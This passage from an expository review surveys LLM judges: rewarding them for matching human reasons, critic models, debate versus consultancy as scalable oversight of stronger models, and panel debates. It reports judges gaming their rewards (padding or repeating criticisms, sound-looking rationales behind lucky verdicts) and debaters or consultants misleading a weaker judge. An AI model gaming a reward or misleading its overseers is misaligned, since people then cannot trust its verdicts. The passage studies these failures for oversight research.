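| 15% of 60 | 8 | 10% is 6 and 5% is 3, so 9 | None yet | B | A |

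Both rules fit both labels, but they lead to opposite verdicts on the third item. If the person had added "B takes the second 20% of the wrong amount" to the first label, the judge would have had good reason to choose the first rule.

More labels can also decide between the two rules, but only if some of them are on pairs where the rules disagree. If the rules disagree on a share d of all pairs, the chance that n random pairs include none of these is (1 − d)ⁿ. With d = 2% and n = 100, that is 13%. Labels are also noisy, so a single label that contradicts a rule doesn't refute it. A large and varied set of labels should still separate these two rules eventually, so reasons mainly reduce the number of labels needed. Reasons can also be wrong or incomplete, since people can leave out what really influenced them.

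The problem is worse in training, because a method that rewards right verdicts also reinforces whatever reasoning preceded a lucky guess. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often right verdicts come with flawed rationales on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written justifications. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the main arguments in each judge's rationale with the annotators' and counted the rationale as flawed if they differed too much. It found flawed rationales in 26% of its own right verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a specialised 7B judge's. These figures include some rationales that made valid points the annotators hadn't.

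Human reasons also made rationales easier to check. The same team labelled 49 rationales as sound or unsound. GPT-5-mini classified 24 of them correctly on its own and 42 when it could compare their main arguments with the human ones.

### Matching a judge's reasons to people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, built MetaJudge to measure whether a judge gives people's reasons, separately from whether it gives their verdicts. It has four steps:

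1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' justifications into single points, drops vague remarks and merges duplicates. The team did this for 1,000 HelpSteer3 items and called the result HelpSteer3-Atomic. Each item has three to seven points.
2. The judge under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict.
3. Another model scores how fully the judge's reasons express each human point, from 0 to 1.
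4. A program pairs human points with the judge's reasons one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total score.

Rationale consistency is that total divided by the number of human points, averaged over all items. The one-to-one rule stops a broad reason such as "B follows the instructions better" from counting toward several human points.

In one item, the task is to write ads for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Annotators preferred response B to response A and made four points: A never names the product, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but because B had the heading "Under 100 Characters" and used emoji. Its reasons matched none of the four points. The larger o3 also chose B, but it compared the ads with the limit and matched three points, for a score of 75%. Both judges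 agreed with the annotators' preference, so the preference label alone can't be used to distinguish a judge that checks the limit from one that relies on the heading.

Across 19 models, consistency and accuracy mostly rose together, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's at similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its aims. Nothing in this experiment involves a model hiding its aims.

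Even the best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. As with PRIMEAPE's coverage scores, there is no human score to compare this with. The splitting step also keeps only criticisms, so a judge gets little credit for correctly describing what the better answer does well. Five reasons can match at most five points, so an item with seven points can't score above 5/7. The choice of evaluator matters less, since two quite different models gave almost the same scores (R² = 0.983). People might still match the points differently from both models.

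The team then used the measure in training. For each item the judge writes eight responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward is 0 if the verdict is wrong and the average precision of the reasons if it is right. Average precision is higher when the reasons that match human points come earlier in the judge's list. For each matching reason, at place k in the list, the team calculates the share of the first k reasons that match, then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human points. With four human points, matches in places 1 and 3 score (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42, while matches in places 4 and 5 score (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. When the team rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

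Adding the reasons raised accuracy on JudgeBench by 9.1 points for Qwen3-14B and 6.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with a control that had the same training but a reward for right verdicts only. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points.

During training, however, both versions matched the human labels about equally often. The advantage appeared on new tests, and *JudgeBench* measures correctness, so these gains don't directly show that the judge agrees more with people. They are consistent with the two-rules problem, because a shortcut that works on the training pairs can fail on others.

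Training on labels alone also made the rationales worse. Consistency on HelpSteer3-Atomic fell from 0.251 before training to 0.211, but rose to 0.372 when the reward included reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% with labels alone, and fell to almost zero when the reward included reasons. That fall is partly a result of the reward's design, because the human points that earn the reward are criticisms.

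### Reconstructing reasons from ratings

Most annotators never wrote down their reasons. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used rejection sampling, in which they had a model generate many candidate lines of reasoning and kept those that passed a check against the human ratings.

1. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, reads an item and the annotators' guidelines, and rates the item 16 times with written reasoning.
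2. A program keeps the first reasoning text that ends in the human rating. If none does, the item drops out.
3. A small judge trains on the remaining texts and ratings.
4. For judges that outsiders can't train, another model rewrites the guidelines. It condenses ten texts per score into step-by-step instructions, and uses typical remarks from 50 texts per score to describe what earns that score.

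The tests covered eight rating tasks on stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot replies. Training with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning raised an 8B judge's average Kendall's tau with human ratings from 0.197 to 0.281. The rewritten guidelines raised the average tau for four larger judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, from 0.316 to 0.361. They also raised agreement among those four judges, measured by intraclass correlation, from 0.580 to 0.621. Rubric clarification without human labels had not improved both kinds of agreement at once. The difference is probably that the editor here saw reasoning selected using human ratings, though some of the gain may come simply from longer, clearer guidelines.

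The results varied by task. When judges rated how engaging short stories were, the trained judge's tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048, while the new guidelines raised the larger judges' average from 0.303 to 0.380.

The filter is a weak test because it checks only that a text leads to the person's rating, not that the person reasoned that way. If the model's ratings were spread evenly over a five-point scale, at least one of 16 attempts would match any given human rating with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 97%, whatever the reasoning, though real ratings cluster more. Any information in the texts about these annotators' standard comes from their ratings and guidelines. The texts can still help a small judge learn how to get from an item to a rating, which it may not learn from the rating alone.

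### Counting a right verdict as an error

In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) had reasons written by human raters and a practical need for them. At Netflix, an AI system writes short texts explaining why a viewer might like a title, and a judge passes or fails each text on three criteria. If the judge fails a text, its reason goes back to the writing model as an instruction for revision, so a correct "fail" with the wrong reason leads to the wrong revision.

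Suppose a rater fails a text because it calls a tragedy light-hearted, and the judge fails it because it sounds generic. The team's method, reasoning-aligned rubric tuning, counts this as an error because the reasons differ, whereas ordinary tuning counts it as a success because the verdicts match.

In each round, the judge applies the current rubric to texts that people have labelled. A program collects the texts on which the judge and the raters disagree. When both label a text "fail", a second model compares the judge's reason with the rater's, and the program adds any mismatch to the list of errors. A third model then rewrites the rubric to correct the errors. The program keeps the version that scores best on separate validation data, using a score that gives most weight to catching bad texts. The benchmark had about 900 texts. The second model's comparisons matched those of trained raters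 on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons.

The ablation used the same loop, except that the rewriting model received only the wrong labels. Kong and colleagues ran both loops on eight random splits of the data and measured the change from the original rubric on held-out texts.

On the first criterion, reasons improved the judge's detection of bad texts more than labels alone did, but also made it reject more good ones. On the second, the original rubric left little room for improvement, and the methods tied. On the third, every rewrite based on labels alone made the judge much worse at catching bad texts, so the program essentially kept the original rubric. With reasons, the judge caught more bad texts, agreed more often with the raters about why those texts failed, and passed slightly more good texts.

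This is fairly direct evidence that reasons can improve both verdicts and explanations. But the loop with reasons also gave the rewriting model extra examples to learn from. A control that added the same number of randomly chosen, correctly failed texts would show how much of the gain came from the reasons.

### Labels alone against labels with reasons

Much of the work on this comparison concerns reward models, judges whose verdicts are used to train another model. Traditional reward models return only a number. In 2024 Ankner and colleagues introduced Critique-out-Loud, a reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tested adding critiques from other models to the training data, and found that one high-quality critique was worth roughly 40 ordinary preference pairs.

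Zhang and colleagues also trained the same 8B judge on ratings without the reasoning texts. Its average tau was 0.191, slightly below the untrained judge's 0.197 and far below the 0.281 with reasoning. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning texts in the training data, because the judge trained without them also stopped reasoning before it rated new items. Separating the two effects would require a judge trained on ratings alone that still reasons at test time.

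Wang and colleagues, whose method is called RM-NLHF, compared existing reward models and found mixed results. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, those that return only a number beat those that write critiques. But a 32B model trained with RM-NLHF scored 73.0 on average, ahead of a 70B model that returns only a number (71.8). These models differ in training data as well as in whether they write critiques.

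RM-NLHF rewards a judge for covering the main arguments of human critiques, but only when its verdict is right. For pairs without a human critique, a helper model predicts the reward. A judge trained without the helper, rewarded for its reasons on pairs with critiques and only for its verdicts on the rest, did worse than one rewarded only for its verdicts on all pairs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, go further. They used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques. A helper learns from these critiques to list the key points for any pair, and a checker marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m, u and e as the three counts, the critique scores

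2m / (2m + u + 2e),

so getting a point wrong costs more than omitting it. The judge earns this as a bonus for a right verdict. If all its attempts at a pair fail, it tries once more with the key points and the checker's marks, but without the human label. After training, the judge works without the helper.

The table compares the methods against training on labels alone. Accuracy is in percent, and the last two rows show the EnGRICH team's own test of MetaJudge's reward.

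| Method | Judge | Measure | Labels alone | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaJudge reward | Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, *JudgeBench* | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| MetaJudge reward | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Accuracy, *JudgeBench* | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Reconstructed reasoning | 8B judge | Kendall's tau, eight tasks | 0.191 | 0.281 |
| RM-NLHF | 7B judge | Accuracy, seven test sets | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| EnGRICH | Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, seven test sets | 65.9 | 69.2 |
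| EnGRICH | Gemma3-12B | Accuracy, seven test sets | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| MetaJudge reward, retested | Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, seven test sets | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| MetaJudge reward, retested | Gemma3-12B | Accuracy, seven test sets | 67.4 | 66.6 |

The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8 for the full method, but the method's seven results average 63.4, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

Reasons help in every team's test of its own method, but much less when another team tests it. The retest of MetaJudge was uneven because its reward needs human reasons and could use only 12,000 pairs, while the judge trained on labels had all 60,000. MetaJudge matched that judge with a fifth of the data, which could even count in favour of reasons. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs in the retest and scored 66.3 and 67.2, about the same as labels alone, so a smaller dataset can't explain its result.

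Li and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence on the effect of quantity. They kept all the pairs and labels fixed and varied the number of pairs with human critiques from 0 to 12,000. Accuracy and critique quality both rose with that number. But a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, had turned each critique into key points and supplied marks for training the checker, so some of the benefit may come from that model rather than the annotators.

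### Learning the wording instead of the standard

A judge can learn to copy annotators' phrasing without learning what they look for. If annotators often write that an answer "misses the point of the question", the judge may write the same about answers that address the question.

The EnGRICH team also trained judges to imitate the 12,000 human critiques directly, with mixed results. Gemma3-12B's average accuracy rose from 63.1 to 65.2, but Qwen3-4B's fell from 62.9 to 61.4, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.3 to 46.2.

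Rewarding a judge for similarity to human critiques can also cause problems. In early RM-NLHF experiments, the reward was the share of human arguments that the judge's critique covered, and the judge learned to write far too many criticisms. When the measure also penalised irrelevant points, long training produced judges that repeated the same criticism. Their reward for reasons rose while their verdicts got worse. RM-NLHF then instructed the model that measured similarity to check for repetition first.

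MetaJudge's one-to-one matching blocks credit for repeated reasons, but its training reward doesn't penalize extra ones. Average precision never falls when a judge adds reasons to the end of its list, where they may produce another match, and the five-reason limit doesn't apply during training.

After RM-NLHF training, critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 after training on labels alone. They also used "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less. The team sees this as more precise criticism, but it could also reflect the annotators' harsher tone, so the change in vocabulary is weak evidence either way.

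A better check is whether the judge's reasons still match people's on material from other annotators. MetaJudge's training raised consistency by 0.121 on HelpSteer3-Atomic, whose annotators had supplied the training reasons, but by only 0.014 on creative writing that a different group had annotated. Training on labels alone lowered consistency on the creative writing by 0.071, so the human reasons did prevent a loss, but most of the improvement was limited to the kind of items and annotators that the judge had trained on.

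## Giving the judge a critique from another model

Human reasons are scarce because people have to write them. A second model, the critic, can supply outside reasons with less human effort by assessing the answer before the judge decides. Reward models that write critiques before scoring differ from this setup because they write their own critiques, just as a judge writes its own rationale. If a weak judge puts the jacket's price at $100, its own rationale will probably support that price, but a stronger critic may point out the mistake.

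When the critic sees the same item as the judge, its critique adds no information beyond what is in the item, just like a rubric that a model writes from the item alone. The critique can still help a judge that would have missed a flaw but recognises it once it is pointed out, so protocols with critics rely on flaws being easier to check than to find. In some experiments the critic also has evidence that the judge can't see, so its critique contains new information.

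### Checkable and uncheckable objections

Suppose a model is asked to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. Its program sets "best" to 0, goes through the list, replaces "best" with each larger number it finds, and then returns "best". The program works on [2, 7, 5], so a judge that tries only this list will accept it. Here are three objections that a critic might write.

| Objection | Is it true? | What the judge can do |
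|---|---|---|
| "On [−3, −1] it returns 0, but the answer is −1." | Yes | Trace two steps and confirm it |
| "On [4, 9] it returns 4, but the answer is 9." | No | Trace two steps and reject it |
| "The code is fragile and mishandles unusual inputs." | Yes | Decide whether to trust the critic |

A judge that traces the program on [−3, −1] learns that the program is wrong, no matter how unreliable the critic is. The remark about fragility is also true, but a critic could write it about almost any program, and it gives the judge no input to trace.

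The value of an uncheckable objection depends on how often the critic objects to good answers. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, h the share of wrong answers the critic objects to, and f the share of right answers it objects to. After an objection, the probability that the answer is wrong is

wh / (wh + (1 − w)f).

With w = 0.3, h = 0.8 and f = 0.05, an objection raises the probability from 30% to 87%. If the critic objects to everything, h and f are both 1 and the probability stays at 30%.

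Models told to review something tend to object. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models reviewed claims that each had a known flaw. A human annotator read 100 of the reviews and found that all raised some concern, but only 44 identified the actual flaw.

### From helping people to debating before a judge

Early experiments gave critiques to people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that a person had written to be misleading. The models seemed to detect some flaws that their critiques left out, since their critiques lagged behind their ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones, and this gap didn't clearly narrow in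 larger models.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Critiques with more claims identified more real bugs but also contained more false reports. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's output caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false reports.

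CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person rated answers from the original flawless group that poorly 6% of the time. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

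These experiments belong to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In debate, a related method, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which the judge sees an argument from only one model, for one answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a story. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The table shows how often the judge chose the right answer.

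| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, with no opponent to expose the error. The results also depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell.

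Debate helped much less when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested four judges on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate clearly beat answering without help only for GPT-3.5. For Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference could be chance, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate. On the tasks where debate judges couldn't see the article, judges did best when they were given the article to read themselves.

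Debate beat consultancy partly because the consultant was made to defend wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the model chose which answer to defend. With only a consultant, judges were usually right when the model was right and usually misled when it was wrong. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less accurate when the model was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. However, the opponent had to disagree every time, so judges could learn nothing from the mere fact that it objected.

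### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that requirement in May 2026. Their protocol, proposer-critic debate, has four steps:

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer.
2. The same strong model, now acting as the critic, reads the answer and writes whether it agrees and why.
3. The proposer and the critic each write two further speeches, without seeing the other's speech from the same round.
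4. A weaker judge reads all of this and decides whether the answer is correct.

Consultancy drops the critic and keeps the proposer's speeches, so the proposer defends an answer it chose itself. To isolate other parts, opening-only debate drops the speeches in step 3, and the answer-only protocol gives the judge just the task and the answer.

The team used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where an answer counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where an answer must match the solution grid exactly. Programs therefore assign all the labels. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 on these labels, as a percentage, for all four protocols. The scores come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the June update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal.

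| Debaters and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Opening-only debate | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, judged by Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, judged by GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
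| Qwen3.5 35B, judged by Qwen3 4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

On the first three pairings, macro-F1 was 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The logic results are less precise because they rest on only 120 puzzles, and the 95% interval for the Opus pairing runs from 6 to 26 points. The differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points on the other two pairings, where the experiment was large enough to detect gains of about 3 to 5 points.

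One reader of the June update objected that macro-F1 penalises judges that approve most answers, as judges in consultancy tend to do. A judge that approved everything would score only 38 if 61% of the answers were correct. In reply, Elasky and colleagues reported gains of 7.6 to 10.9 points in plain accuracy and 13.1 to 14.3 points in balanced accuracy on the three pairings that had improved, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the result.

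Most of the gain over consultancy came from catching wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pairing, wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 16.0% of all items to 8.7%, while correct answers that it rejected stayed at about 3.5%. About a quarter of the answers were wrong, so the judge went from accepting roughly six in ten of them to accepting one in three. Accepted wrong answers fell from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus.

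Under the answer-only protocol, Opus 4.5 often rejected correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve itself, and these wrong rejections made up 21.0% of all items. With the critic's opening, they fell to 0.8%, while wrong acceptances rose slightly. A critic can therefore correct an overly harsh judge as well as an overly generous one, provided the critic is free to agree.

### The critic's opening produced the gain

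Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference on any of the three pairings that gained. Judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of items. For the smaller Qwen pairing, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but macro-F1 didn't improve. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues had also found that extra rounds of debate didn't help.

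An opening-only debate used about half as many tokens as a full one for the larger Qwen pairing, and cost about 2 cents per problem instead of 6. These results concern verdicts on finished answers. Rebuttals might still help train the debaters, which this experiment didn't attempt.

Extra text or computation alone also didn't explain the gain. In a preliminary test on code, Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second proposer that wrote and defended its own answer. Compared with using one consultant, this changed macro-F1 by 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing, which could be due to chance, and lowered it by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

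The size of the gain depended heavily on the judge's prompt and ability. The main prompt included instructions for the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace the code itself. Elasky and colleagues kept the answers and speeches the same but removed these and similar instructions, and also tried Qwen3.5 122B as the judge.

| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
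| Qwen3.5 35B, main prompt | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, simpler prompt | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, main prompt | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B, simpler prompt | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 |

Debate scores hardly changed, but consultancy scores rose, so the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3 with the simpler prompt, 3.3 with the stronger judge, and 1.9 with both. The 1.9-point gain could be due to chance. So about half of the original gain for this pairing came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse when it worked without a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. They didn't repeat the logic tests with a simpler prompt, so the gains there may be inflated too.

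A simpler prompt lowered GPT-OSS-20B's scores by 2 to 7 points, partly because the share of debates in which the judge gave a valid verdict fell from over 99% to 87%.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critique instead of summarising or trusting it.

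The next table compares these conditions with the results. The critic's macro-F1 can be calculated from the error rates in the May paper by counting its "agree" or "disagree" as a verdict. Claude Opus measured checking by reviewing transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recording whether the judge had done its own verification.

| Debaters and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's, answer only | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate | Gain over consultancy |
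|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 85.6 | 66.1 | 99% | 98% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 89.8 | 71.9 | 88% | 91% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 74.1 | 62.1 | 100% | 100% | 15.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B / 20B | 73.1 | 78.9 | 82% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 73.5 | 72.9 | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

Both conditions hold for the three pairings that gained and fail for the two that didn't. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking answers than at writing them, so that alone doesn't distinguish the two groups.

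Two transcripts show the difference in checking. One problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, Qwen3.5 35B tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried a tree with three nodes, whose total can't be less than 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and saw that the program accepted a smaller total.

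In the other transcript, the critic correctly objected that a program printed 4 for an input of 0 when it should have printed 1. GPT-OSS-20B responded with a table that incorrectly listed this case as handled separately, and accepted the answer with 99% confidence.

The five pairings can't show that both conditions are necessary, because no pairing met only one of them. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and note that it is hard to separate from general differences in ability.

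The evidence that the critic's advantage over the judge matters is stronger, because the test with a better judge changed that advantage within one pairing. The critic stayed the same while the judge's answer-only score rose from 66.1 to 80.1, and the gain from debate fell by three quarters.

The evidence for checking is weaker. A judge that blindly copied the critic's stance would have beaten consultancy by 16, 13 and 13 points on the three successful pairings, close to the actual gains of 14, 14 and 16. The critic's advantage alone could therefore explain these results. The experiment also didn't include a critic that wrote only "agree" or "disagree", a comparison that would have shown how much the critic's arguments mattered.

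In June, Elasky and colleagues reported signs of such copying. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, and they wrote that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping". Some of this drop would occur without copying, because critics make more mistakes on questions that judges also find hard. The judge and critic also came from the same model family and may share blind spots. Still, the drop seems at odds with the 98% checking rate, which covers only correct verdicts and which no human reviewer verified.

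Checking a critique matters most when the critic can't be trusted. The critics in this study objected to correct answers on 0.8% to 1.7% of logic puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% of programming problems. In one case, the critic left out a step when tracing a correct program, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. A judge that copied this critic would have rejected the program. If the critic were always right, its verdict would be enough and a weaker judge would be unnecessary.

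The June update also added three pairings on mathematics. The larger Qwen pairing gained again, from 53.5 in consultancy to 69.0 in debate, and the smaller one showed no clear gain. The GPT-OSS pairing, which hadn't gained on code, rose from 68.2 to 74.6. But its judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the answer, so debate only avoided the harm done by the proposer's one-sided defence in consultancy. Debate can therefore score higher than consultancy even when the critic doesn't help the judge more than seeing the answer alone.

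Debate can also mislead a weak judge. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako tested GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3 8B debaters with a Qwen3 4B judge. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. In one coding test where two proposers debated their own solutions, the GPT-5-nano judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 39% in consultancy and 30% when it saw only the solutions. Elasky and Nakasako thought the judge saw two confident debaters and assumed at least one had to be right.

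The May paper instead attributes this result to the coding benchmark. An audit of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 646, such as ambiguous instructions and tests that rejected valid programs. If a debate persuaded the judge that a program met the instructions, but a faulty test rejected it, the judge's verdict would count as a false acceptance. The two explanations have not been separated, and both could be partly right.

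A less adversarial exchange than debate may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The paper reports that this beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger ones. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreed solution than to decide between two sophisticated arguments.

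### Critiques of subjective answers

Elasky and colleagues hope critics will also help with tasks such as judging research proposals or creative writing, but they haven't tested this. Several features of code and logic made their critiques useful, and these features may be missing when the labels are human opinions.

A single failed input proves that a program is wrong, but one fault rarely determines which of two birthday greetings people prefer. Suppose a critic writes that greeting A contains the cliché "another trip around the sun". The judge can confirm that the phrase is there, but not that readers minded it. Even after checking the critique, the judge still has to predict how much weight people give to each quality.

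The critic may also be no better than the judge at the task. A stronger model can be much better at finding bugs but no better at predicting a particular group's taste. If the critic and the judge share a view of good writing that the human raters don't, as the judges in Mukherjee and colleagues' study partly did, the critique will make the judge more confident but no more likely to agree with the raters. Comparing both models' verdicts with a small set of human labels can show in advance whether the critic agrees with people more than the judge does.

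Critics that look for faults may lower all of a judge's scores without improving its ranking of the answers. When a judge compares two answers, a critic that reviews only one of them may bias the judge towards the other.

When people disagree, pooled labels can make a judge look better than it is, as He and colleagues found. A critique that argues for the majority's view could raise the judge's agreement with such a label while ignoring a reasonable minority.

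Results from model judges may not apply to human ones either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, all on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people correct their judgments but didn't do the same for the weaker models. Early successes with human readers, such as those of Saunders and colleagues, are therefore limited evidence that a critique will improve a model judge's verdicts.

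## Judges that discuss a case with one another

A critic advises the judge, which makes the decision. In a panel debate, every participant is a judge, and their discussion can correct mistakes or spread them.

### The steps of a panel debate and its separable parts

Most panel debates follow the same procedure:

1. Each of N judges receives the item and independently returns a verdict, usually with a rationale.
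2. A program passes each judge's output to some or all of the other judges.
3. Each judge reads what it received and keeps or changes its verdict. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for T rounds, or until the judges agree.
4. A rule combines the last verdicts, usually a majority vote for choices and an average for scores.

This takes N × (T + 1) model calls, so five judges with two rounds of discussion need 15. When such a panel beats a single judge, any of these parts could be responsible:

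- The number of verdicts. Combining several verdicts cancels some independent errors, even if the judges never communicate.
- The roles. A designer can tell one judge to be strict and another to be lenient, or give each a profession.
- The arguments read. A judge may learn about a flaw from another judge's rationale.
- The scores seen. Learning that a colleague gave a 2 may pull a judge's own score down, whatever the colleague's reasons.
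- The rounds. Each extra round gives the judges another chance to correct a mistake or to introduce one.

Discussion can also look more useful than it is. Suppose three judges assess the jacket item and start with A, A and B. A majority vote would already give A. If the third judge then reads the others' arithmetic and switches to A, the transcript shows a corrected mistake, but the panel's verdict hasn't changed. With three judges and two options, discussion can change a majority verdict only if a judge in the majority switches. An average of scores is more sensitive because every revision moves it.

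Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of debate between language models, most of them about answering questions rather than judging. They count roughly a dozen design decisions that interact in any such system. In most systems, every model reads every other model's full text, and a vote then settles the answer. They found that designers choose this setup by convention, without a systematic comparison of the alternatives.

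### An early gain of two questions

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) brought panel debate to LLM judging. It used 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from the open model Vicuna-13B. The human reference was the majority vote of three annotators. In the main set-up, two copies of the same judge model with different personas alternated for two turns each.

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 61.3% as a single judge to 63.8% as a panel, a gain of two questions out of 80. ChatGPT's rose from 53.8% to 60.0%, a gain of five questions. Even if the GPT-4 panel changed only two verdicts, two random changes would both be improvements a quarter of the time.

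On a second task, rating conversational replies from Topical-Chat, the GPT-4 panel's average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.684, compared with 0.658 for GPT-4 alone. The panel's correlation was higher for naturalness (0.630 versus 0.532) but lower for groundedness (0.722 versus 0.774).

Chan and colleagues reported that diverse roles were essential. When both ChatGPT judges had the same role description, the panel's accuracy was 53.8%, the same as a single judge's. The difference from the panel with diverse roles is again only five questions, and the temperature setting may explain it. The judges ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic. Two copies of one model with the same instructions are then unlikely to disagree much, so the personas may have been the panel's main source of variety. Sampling at a higher temperature, or using two different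 models, might have added variety without personas.

How the judges communicated also seemed to matter. Three judges reached 60% accuracy when they spoke in turn and 55% when they spoke simultaneously, a difference of four questions. More turns brought no clear improvement.

### Adding rounds, roles and a search engine

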